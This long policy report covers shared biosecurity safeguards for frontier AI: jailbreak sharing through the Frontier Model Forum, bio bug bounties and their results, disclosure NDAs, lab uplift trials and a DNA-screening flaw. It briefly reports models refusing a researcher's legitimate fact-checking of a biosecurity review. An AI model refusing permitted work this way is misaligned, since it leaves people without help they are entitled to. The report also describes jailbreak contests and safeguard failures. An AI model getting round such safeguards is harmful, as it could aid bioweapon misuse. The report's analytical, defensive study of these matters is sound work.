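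The Forum has some advantages over that programme. With only six members, one that shares nothing is easy to notice, and the members will deal with each other for years. A biological attack assisted by any company's model would also damage the whole industry, so a company that shares a jailbreak gains something when a rival fixes it. But a small group depends heavily on its most active contributors. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the jailbreaks. If they do, the loss of either would leave little to share.

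Companies also contribute more readily when a report protects their own business. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. Each company loses money if a rival copies its model, whereas a warning about a biology filter mostly helps others. Frequent reports about copying would therefore be weak evidence that companies also share warnings about biology filters.

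Speed is the other recurring problem. Automated Indicator Sharing was built to deliver warnings quickly, but an indicator can be useless without context, which takes an analyst time to add. A company that finds a jailbreak also has a reason to wait, because telling five rivals before it has repaired its own model increases the risk of a leak. In the meantime, the rivals remain exposed. Software researchers handle this conflict with deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Nobody should publish a biological jailbreak because a deadline has passed, but the Forum's members could agree on a limit to how long a finder may wait before telling the others.

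### Secrecy and competition law

The Forum has good reason to keep the reports themselves secret, but that reason does not apply to the number of serious reports or the median time taken to fix the problems they describe. Some might object that totals can mislead, because a rise could mean either weaker safeguards or a more thorough search, and that members will share less if they expect bad publicity. Publishing combined figures for all six companies after a delay of some months would address most of this objection.

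Sharing also raises antitrust concerns, because rivals who meet in private may fix prices or agree to keep a newcomer out. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, because technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws. Congress had attacks on computer systems in mind, so it is uncertain whether the exemption covers information about a jailbreak that draws out biological knowledge.

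Sharing reports of jailbreaks fits the agencies' reasoning well. Sharing capabilities of concern is legally riskier, because telling a competitor what an unreleased model can do may also reveal when a product is coming and how good it will be. Joint decisions carry more legal risk than either. If six companies agreed to delay a release or refuse the same customer, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott even if their motive was safety. The Forum avoids much of this risk by exchanging information and letting each member decide what to do with it. This also means the Forum cannot force a slow member to fix a problem.

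The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three Forum members hope to launch a safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that their model is FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine and expel its members, but a federal agency supervises it. A private body with similar powers over AI companies could set deadlines for repairs to safeguards, though a penalised developer would have stronger grounds to complain that its largest competitors had written the rules.

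## Bounties for finding flaws in biological safeguards

Many people who are good at breaking AI safeguards work for neither an AI company nor a government. A bounty programme pays such people to report flaws privately to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties on their biological safeguards, each covering only the company's own models. Anthropic has published detailed results from two early contests, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

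### How a bounty works

The company first chooses who may take part. For its 2025 programmes, OpenAI asked applicants for their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, and it also invited biological red-teamers it already trusted. Vetting keeps out some people who might misuse a working attack. Accepted participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse to answer. The company keeps these questions secret because they show which answers it considers most dangerous.

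OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their top reward for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI usually requires a single prompt, entered in a new chat, to get the model to answer every question on the list. Both companies decide for themselves whether the answers are detailed enough to count. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale according to an internal rubric.

When a report arrives, staff try to reproduce the attack, check whether they already knew about it and judge how serious it is, a process security teams call triage. Engineers then repair the safeguard and, ideally, run the same attack again.

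*From bugs to bypasses*, which UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in September 2025, considers how far software companies' methods for handling flaws suit AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies broadly welcomed bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after release. They recommended a clearly defined scope and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They also advised companies to address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to look for more. They warned that triage can take a lot of work and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Paying for reports does little to improve safeguards if a company has no staff free to act on them.

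### OpenAI's four programmes

OpenAI began with a contest for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). It followed with contests for GPT-5 in September (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025) and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026, it replaced these contests with a standing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

| Model | Announced | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Other fixed reward |
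|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Ten | $25,000 for the first | $10,000 for the first team to clear all ten with several prompts |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | Ten | $25,000 for the first | $10,000 on the same terms |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Five | $25,000 for the first, raised to $50,000 in July | None |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | July 2026 | Number not public | $50,000 | None |

From GPT-5 onwards, the contest rules also required the attack to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. An attack that triggered it could earn only a discretionary award, even if an organised group with spare accounts could still use it.

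The GPT-5.5 contest covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If nobody won, that would be weak evidence about GPT-5.5's safeguards in ordinary ChatGPT, where the filters may be set up differently.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in any of these programmes, what it paid them or what it fixed as a result. The only hint about the results is that OpenAI raised the GPT-5.5 reward 18 days before testing closed. Participants had been at work since 28 April, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI gave no reason for the increase. Perhaps nobody had won by July, or perhaps it wanted to offer the same amount for both models.

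### What Anthropic's contests found

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of Anthropic's early contests. In one, the company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten prohibited questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A filter that blocks too much is easier to defend, so the result is weaker evidence about the more lenient filters that Anthropic could put into service.

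In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four participants cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 for two who had not won an advertised prize.

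If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported no successes. The company offered no prizes until the third day. The money may have drawn in more effort, but participants had also had longer to learn how the filter behaved.

The later contest also casts doubt on how much the earlier one proved. One participant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the earlier contest had had the same chance, the probability that all of them would fail is

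(1 − 1/339)¹⁸³ ≈ 0.58

The earlier result was therefore more likely than not even if the prototype was no stronger than the system that failed in February. This comparison is rough because the questions, filters and participants all differed. Even so, a contest of this size cannot distinguish a nearly unbreakable safeguard from one that one attacker in several hundred can defeat.

Anthropic kept raising its rewards. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers the company had not yet released. The contest ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. Its standing programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Participants get free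 access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters.

Anthropic's pages on these later programmes do not give the number of participants, awards or repairs. The company published bounty results when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but they concerned cybersecurity. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 1,000 hours of public testing produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks. Anthropic's system card for the model lists no bounty among the biological tests.

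The February 2025 figures also describe filters that Anthropic has since replaced. Retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable in August 2026, can fix old flaws and introduce new ones, so a company would need to rerun at least the winning attacks before relying on an earlier result.

### What a count of winners can show

A contest may have few winners because the safeguards are strong or because too few skilled people thought it worth entering. Anthropic's demonstration paid out about $15 per hour of attack. If one participant in 339 won OpenAI's current reward of $50,000, the average participant could expect about $150. Experts have better odds, but they also have other well-paid work. The NDA removes another motive, because a winner cannot publish the discovery and build a reputation on it.

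*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional flaws in its computer security, more than three times the $50,000 it offers for a universal biological jailbreak. This doesn't prove that $50,000 is too little. UK AISI's expert needed just over seven hours to jailbreak the stronger of two models in its published comparison, and $50,000 would be excellent pay for a day's work. But the reward may be too low for safeguards that take months to break, which are the ones a company would most want experts to test.

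Someone who finds an attack could also sell it. To catch attacks that nobody reports, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

How a contest defines success matters as much as the prize money. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first contest rewarded only a single jailbreak that worked on every question, since one that worked on some would still reveal worrying gaps. An attacker with a particular project may need only one answer. Two of the four successful participants in the demonstration got all eight answers without a method that Anthropic considered universal. OpenAI's 2025 contests offered a fixed prize for answering every question without a universal jailbreak, but the GPT-5.5 contest left any such award to the company's discretion.

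Companies have good reason to pay the most for universal jailbreaks, because people with little skill can reuse them. But a company that rewards only universal jailbreaks will hear less about narrower flaws, and the number of winners will make its safeguard look stronger than it is.

A success does not show how much harm an attack could do. In the demonstration, Anthropic used an automated grader to compare each answer with one from an unprotected model. A close match meant that the filter had failed to block information the model could provide, not that the information was correct or that a novice could use it.

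The contest was also easier than a real attack because the grader gave participants quick feedback, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test an answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged for the whole week, while in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the flaw they were exploiting. However, real attackers have no deadline and do not have to give the company their names.

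### Whether a finder can warn a second company

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing any flaw outside its programme without express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, who also tests AI safeguards, argue that these terms leave it unclear whether a researcher who finds a flaw may warn another developer. The full agreements are not public and may contain exceptions, but a cautious researcher would have to ask permission before giving such a warning.

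The restriction applies to participants but not to Anthropic, which may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely under the programme's terms. Anthropic could pass a jailbreak to OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum without asking the person who found it, but that person would need Anthropic's consent to do the same. Neither company has said how often it shares bounty reports with rivals.

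Anthropic has looser rules for other kinds of flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for ordinary computer security, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other services. It also has an unpaid channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without an NDA, and finders may tell other affected companies.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the cybersecurity channel after the US government had forced it to suspend Fable. The subject matter may also explain some of it. Defenders can often use a published software flaw to protect their own systems, but the public can do little with a published biological jailbreak. That is a strong reason to forbid publication, but not to stop a finder from privately telling another developer's safety team.

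The other developer may have no suitable way to receive the warning. When Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they had. Google argued that such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe an attack method. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Google and SpaceXAI make the two models that FAR.AI broke in its July 2026 comparison, so some of the companies that could have learned most from outside researchers were also the hardest to contact.

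### Bounties that cover several developers

No public bounty appears to test several developers' biological safeguards under common rules. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* describes an independent bounty programme that collects jailbreaks and tries them on different companies' models, but it does not mention a biological question set. UK AISI helped judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a public contest to make AI agents break their rules, but the contest was not designed to measure biological safeguards. Professional Security reports that the institute drew on its judging experience for its advice with the NCSC.

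OpenAI and Anthropic use different secret questions and grade the answers by different standards, so even if both published their success rates, readers couldn't use them to compare the two companies' protections. A joint contest could give the same people the same number of hours on each model, with questions written by an outside body. Using outside questions would also prevent a company from tuning its filter, perhaps unintentionally, to questions it had written itself.

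The organisers could avoid pointing attackers to the weakest model by giving each company its own result immediately and publishing the full comparison only after the companies had fixed the flaws. They would still have to persuade companies to enter, and the company that expected to come last would have the least reason to agree.

### The case for and against common disclosure rules

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than faults for one company to fix alone. UK AISI and the NCSC had already asked in 2025 how organisations could work together on attacks that transfer between models, but did not answer the question.

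Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse that would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every report by one standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish aggregate figures on how serious the flaws were and how long each company took to fix them. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that since 1988 has passed reports of software flaws to affected companies and given them time to fix the flaws before publication. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

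Common grading would help settle disputes. When someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also have an interest, because better pay and public credit would benefit people who do their kind of work.

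A clearinghouse would also create new dangers. It would hold working attacks on every major model, and a thief could take them all. If it told five companies about a jailbreak and four fixed it within a week, people at those four companies and the clearinghouse would know how to attack the fifth company's model. UK AISI and the NCSC also noted that it is hard to judge how serious a flaw is without knowing where a company has deployed the model. In biology, the clearinghouse would need experts who could judge whether an answer would help an attacker, and such experts are scarce.

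It would have less power over slow companies than its software counterpart does, because it could not threaten to publish the details of a biological jailbreak. Keeping an attack secret reduces the danger. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the highest to one that is already public. Publishing repair times might still embarrass a company into acting.

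A less ambitious change would be to rewrite the NDAs. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose letting companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allowing finders to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed and to warn governments and other affected developers privately. This seems the better place to start, because OpenAI and Anthropic could do it now without setting up a new organisation. They could limit the risk of leaks by allowing warnings only to a named security contact at each developer. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would then have to appoint someone to receive the warnings.

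## Joint studies of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Before developers decide how strict a filter should be, they need some idea of how much the model's answers would help a novice in the laboratory. A bounty can show that someone got past the filter, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would help that person. If the model barely helps, blocking most biology questions does more harm than good, but if it helps a great deal, even a rare failure of the filter is serious.

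Strict filters can also obstruct biosecurity research. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reports that he asked a group of Claude agents to fact-check his review of the field. Nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he checked the facts by hand.

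Written tests used to help companies with this decision. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, explains that the scores helped to rule out danger as long as models did worse than experts. By early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score that high neither rules out danger nor establishes it, and Anthropic was in roughly this position when it activated ASL-3. The remaining option is to give people real laboratory work and measure whether AI helps them do it.

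### Why companies might share a trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A METR staff member was a senior author on the study, and METR considers skilled organisers harder to find than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so once a team has recruited its participants, it can add another model to the trial fairly easily.

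A joint trial also needs fewer participants. Suppose three companies each want to compare their own model with ordinary internet search, using 75 people in each group. Three separate trials would need 450 people, but one trial with a single internet-only group would need 300. All participants would do the same tasks, so the companies could compare their results.

A joint study may also be more credible, because a company has a stake in findings about its own product. If a study found little uplift, the company could loosen its filters and sell to more biologists. Pooled funding makes it harder for one company to influence or suppress the result, although the whole industry might still prefer a reassuring one. Outsiders therefore need to know who chose the tasks, who judged success and who could stop publication.

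### The study that the Forum funded

The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* on 13 June 2025 that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The announcement did not name the organisation running the study, but it was almost certainly Active Site, whose randomised trial began 13 days later. In both descriptions, novices with AI are compared with novices who have only the internet, and an advisory board reviews the results before publication. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reported the trial's results in February, lists the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as funders.

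Active Site also has a newer study of novices, from 2026. In *Active Site*, a project description for the research training programme MATS, the organisation's staff say they expect the study to provide chat logs, notebook entries and results for each task. They give no findings and name no funders, so there is no basis yet for counting the study as a second Forum study.

The 2025 trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice, not how well the companies' safeguards worked.

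Participants attempted five standard laboratory tasks with low-risk materials. They had the equipment they needed but no instructions beyond the goal of each task and safety training. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks that Active Site designated as core. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet | Probability of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference |
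|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 76% |
| Completed the core task of growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 5.9% |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 2.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

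The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. These results suggest modest help and make a very large benefit for the average novice unlikely. However, the team added the combined analysis afterwards to make up for the low completion rates.

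The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. A trial of this size, like the Los Alamos pilot, could easily miss a rare success, so it is weak evidence about what someone unusually talented or persistent could do.

The result still surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is an opinion, but it gives developers a rough idea of how large an uplift would justify much stricter filters.

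### Who chose the questions, who paid and who could publish

Anthropic's own trials, which informed its ASL-3 decision, are the natural comparison. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including Anthropic's laboratory pilot, as very small or short.

SecureBio's assessments of OpenAI's models are a third arrangement, in which an outside organisation tests the model itself and no novices take part.

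| | Active Site's trial | Anthropic's trials | SecureBio's assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions or tasks | Active Site, after consulting funders and company staff | Anthropic | SecureBio |
| Who paid | The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Presumably Anthropic | SecureBio has income from AI labs, grants and government contracts |
| Who published | Active Site, once its advisory board had approved | Anthropic | SecureBio, with OpenAI also reporting some results |
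| What they measured | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Written plans and a small laboratory pilot | The model's knowledge, skills and refusals |

Active Site's advisory board was only partly independent, although the Forum had described it as independent. Its ten members included the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, and a representative of Sentinel Bio. The board advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Staff from all six of the Forum's member companies also helped with design or operations, though Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over either.

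None of this suggests that anyone tampered with the study. Active Site registered its main outcome before participants started and its statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and it published its analysis code. These steps would have made it difficult to hide an unwelcome result by changing the main outcome or the analysis afterwards. They would not have helped if the board had refused to authorise publication, in which case the public would probably never have seen the results.

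Active Site let participants switch freely between the three companies' models, so the results cannot show which model helped most. This design may have made the trial easier for competitors to support, but it also limits what each company can learn about how strict its own filter should be.

A company working alone can test earlier and use material that nobody else has. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked GPT-6.2 to predict which hypotheses the results would support. The model could not have memorised the results because they were unpublished. But outsiders can't repeat the test on a rival's model, and it does not measure what a novice could do with the predictions.

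### SecureBio as a shared evaluator

SecureBio uses many of the same tests on models from different developers. Its *2025 in Review* reports licensing tests to several leading labs, grants from the Forum, a research contract with CAISI and a part in a contract to supply biological tests to the EU's AI Office. Customers get a tested set of questions without having to write their own, and the results are easier to compare.

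SecureBio has also assessed successive OpenAI models. In April 2026 it had a week to test two early versions of GPT-5.5, which it compared with other developers' leading models. According to its next assessment, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refused more than 90% of high-risk requests, a rate that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the later GPT-6 Astra reached.

The assessment of GPT-6 Astra provided a baseline for the next model. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in one set of high-risk tasks. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested the same way, refused only 2.1%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The versions with full safeguards still blocked every request, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals. It could have mattered if someone had defeated the classifiers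 or OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request in that set. The public release followed on 17 November. This is a much clearer case than the laboratory trial of shared work strengthening a safeguard, because SecureBio repeated the test after the fix and published both figures. However, the result does not show how the model would respond to requests outside that set.

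OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report under its own name, and compared its work with a published standard for independent assessments. However, it depends on AI labs for access and some of its income, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

### From test scores to real-world risk

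Turner's review is mostly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio's results show how large that gap can be. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for experts. These scores don't establish that a novice with this model would outperform a virologist, because experts had already worked out how to ask the questions on the written test.

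A novice using AI in the laboratory has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one by hand. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model to spot a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's opinion of the help they were getting fell, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

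*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), also by Turner, compares the trial with another from the same month, in which novices worked only on computers and AI made them about four times as accurate. Anthropic's small studies had found a similar difference between written plans and practical work. AI seems to help novices much more with answering questions than with finishing an experiment, at least with 2025 models.

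Many biologists attribute this difference to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing laboratory work, but bad advice from the models was probably also a cause. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave wrong advice, so some participants were following a plan that could not have worked. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The next trial could therefore find considerably more uplift if bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, but better models would change little if the main obstacle was participants' lack of practical skill.

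Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn for a similar reason against treating inexperience as a security measure. The work in the trial was also easier than a real attempt, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. However, the short course in AI and fixed timetable may have made the novices look less capable than a determined person would be.

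A new trial at the University of Virginia should help show whether failures come from bad advice or poor technique. Turner and his colleagues plan to recruit about 150 students, most of them already studying biology or a related field, to write or correct laboratory instructions with either AI or a web search. Signature Science, a company that designs uplift studies, will then try to carry out the instructions without knowing which group wrote them, using only harmless organisms and standard cells. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the Hewlett Foundation made the grant in September 2026. If instructions written with AI work much better in trained hands, novices' lack of skill will look like the more important barrier. These students are more experienced than Active Site's novices, so the two trials will not be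 directly comparable.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

Active Site's participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) describes a September 2026 Financial Times report that technology firms were scrambling to reduce the threat of AI-driven bioterrorism. By then, the trial's data were already more than a year old. Developers should not use them to estimate what a current model can do.

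They are more useful as a starting point for measuring change. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Active Site has committed to repeating and refining its method. If later novices attempted the same tasks with the same preparation, a larger gap between the groups would be good evidence that AI had become more helpful. Each trial would need a new internet-only group, because people and search tools change too. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million. That is more than the Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year, but a small amount for six large companies to share.

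An exact repeat would have the same problem with low success rates. Let p₁ be the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

A study would need about 350 participants per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with AI, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Easier tasks would reduce that number but make it harder to compare the new results with the old. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the original tasks but use progress through their intermediate steps as the main outcome, since far more people complete those steps.

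Developers could use cheaper tests in the months between trials. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), another of Turner's newsletters, describes a proposal to study where participants succeeded or failed with AI and match those successes and failures to automated test questions. A developer could then run the questions on every new model. Active Site wants to use its 2026 data similarly, to predict how the same participants would have done with a different model. Later trials would have to check these predictions, or companies would again be relying on scores without knowing what they meant in practice.

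Even regular trials would come too late for some decisions. METR's proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is possible only while the company controls the model, and that a few months of extra risk are tolerable. Trials with teams of experts, which matter most for Anthropic's higher threshold, will also be harder to design because there is no standard result to aim for.

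METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider in advance which results would require their use. Recent biological classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a worrying result to start that work would have to delay its next model or release it without adequate protection.

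## A joint repair of DNA order screening

Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot still needs physical material, and for many biological projects that means ordering synthetic DNA. Before shipping an order, a supplier can compare the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software flags a match, staff can ask who the customer is and why they want the sequence. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene, because an order reveals the product and the buyer.

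A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. Screening therefore protects the public against misuse of any model, including Claude, ChatGPT and open-weight models, and every AI developer benefits from it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an attacker could always get an answer from the fourth model, which had no safeguards. If DNA suppliers stopped half of all such attackers, they would halve the danger from that route.

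*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that companies compile their lists of dangerous sequences independently, so an attacker might try several suppliers in the hope that one will not flag the order. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers found that even suppliers that screened carefully were vulnerable, because their software missed many harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned.

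### How the warning spread

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, found the flaw around October 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They approached two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they dealt directly with the companies' chief executives and chief scientists. The suppliers tested thousands of AI-designed versions of one toxin, and in the worst result the screening software flagged none of them.

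Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their findings to a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One official called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a weakness that defenders do not yet know about. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security executives, and on their advice the team borrowed the method of a computer emergency response team, in which a small group keeps a flaw secret until it has a repair.

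The group grew to include competitors. Twist and IDT, which sell DNA in the same market, worked with RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, and with specialists from Battelle, Aclid and the University of Birmingham. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that offers free screening software, also took part. Jake Beal of RTX BBN asked early on whom the team could safely tell. They decided they could include anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Such a person already knew enough that telling them added little risk, and their help could be valuable.

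Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first repair within one or two weeks. That repair dealt with the original toxin. To find out whether it would work more widely, the team expanded the test to 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins, then improved the software further. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the confidential work took ten months in all.

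Around July 2024 the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) about the flaw and, at the same time, where to get the updated software. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries agree on screening practices through the consortium. James Diggans, who chairs it and works for Twist, said members were grateful that the team had kept the flaw secret until it had a solution. Suppliers outside the original group had waited about nine months for the warning, though some may already have been running the repaired software without knowing why it had been changed.

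The team posted a first version of its paper in December 2024, leaving out much of the sensitive detail, and *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025. According to Wittmann, the team spent at least a year and a half deciding what to publish and how, far longer than the first repair took.

### What the tools caught before and after

For the main test, the team generated about 76,000 designs based on the 72 proteins and sent them to four developers of screening software. The team most wanted the software to catch the designs that, according to computer predictions, were most likely to work like the original proteins.

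| Sequences tested | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 72 original proteins | Nearly all flagged | Not reported separately |
| All AI-designed versions | About 23% flagged by one tool | 72% flagged on average |
| Versions most likely to work | Varied widely, with some tools flagging very few | About 97% flagged |

The figures for all versions come from Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The first describes one tool and the second, 72%, is an average, so they do not show a rise of 49 percentage points. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the repaired software missed about 3% of versions, which is compatible with the 72% average only if it refers to the versions most likely to work.

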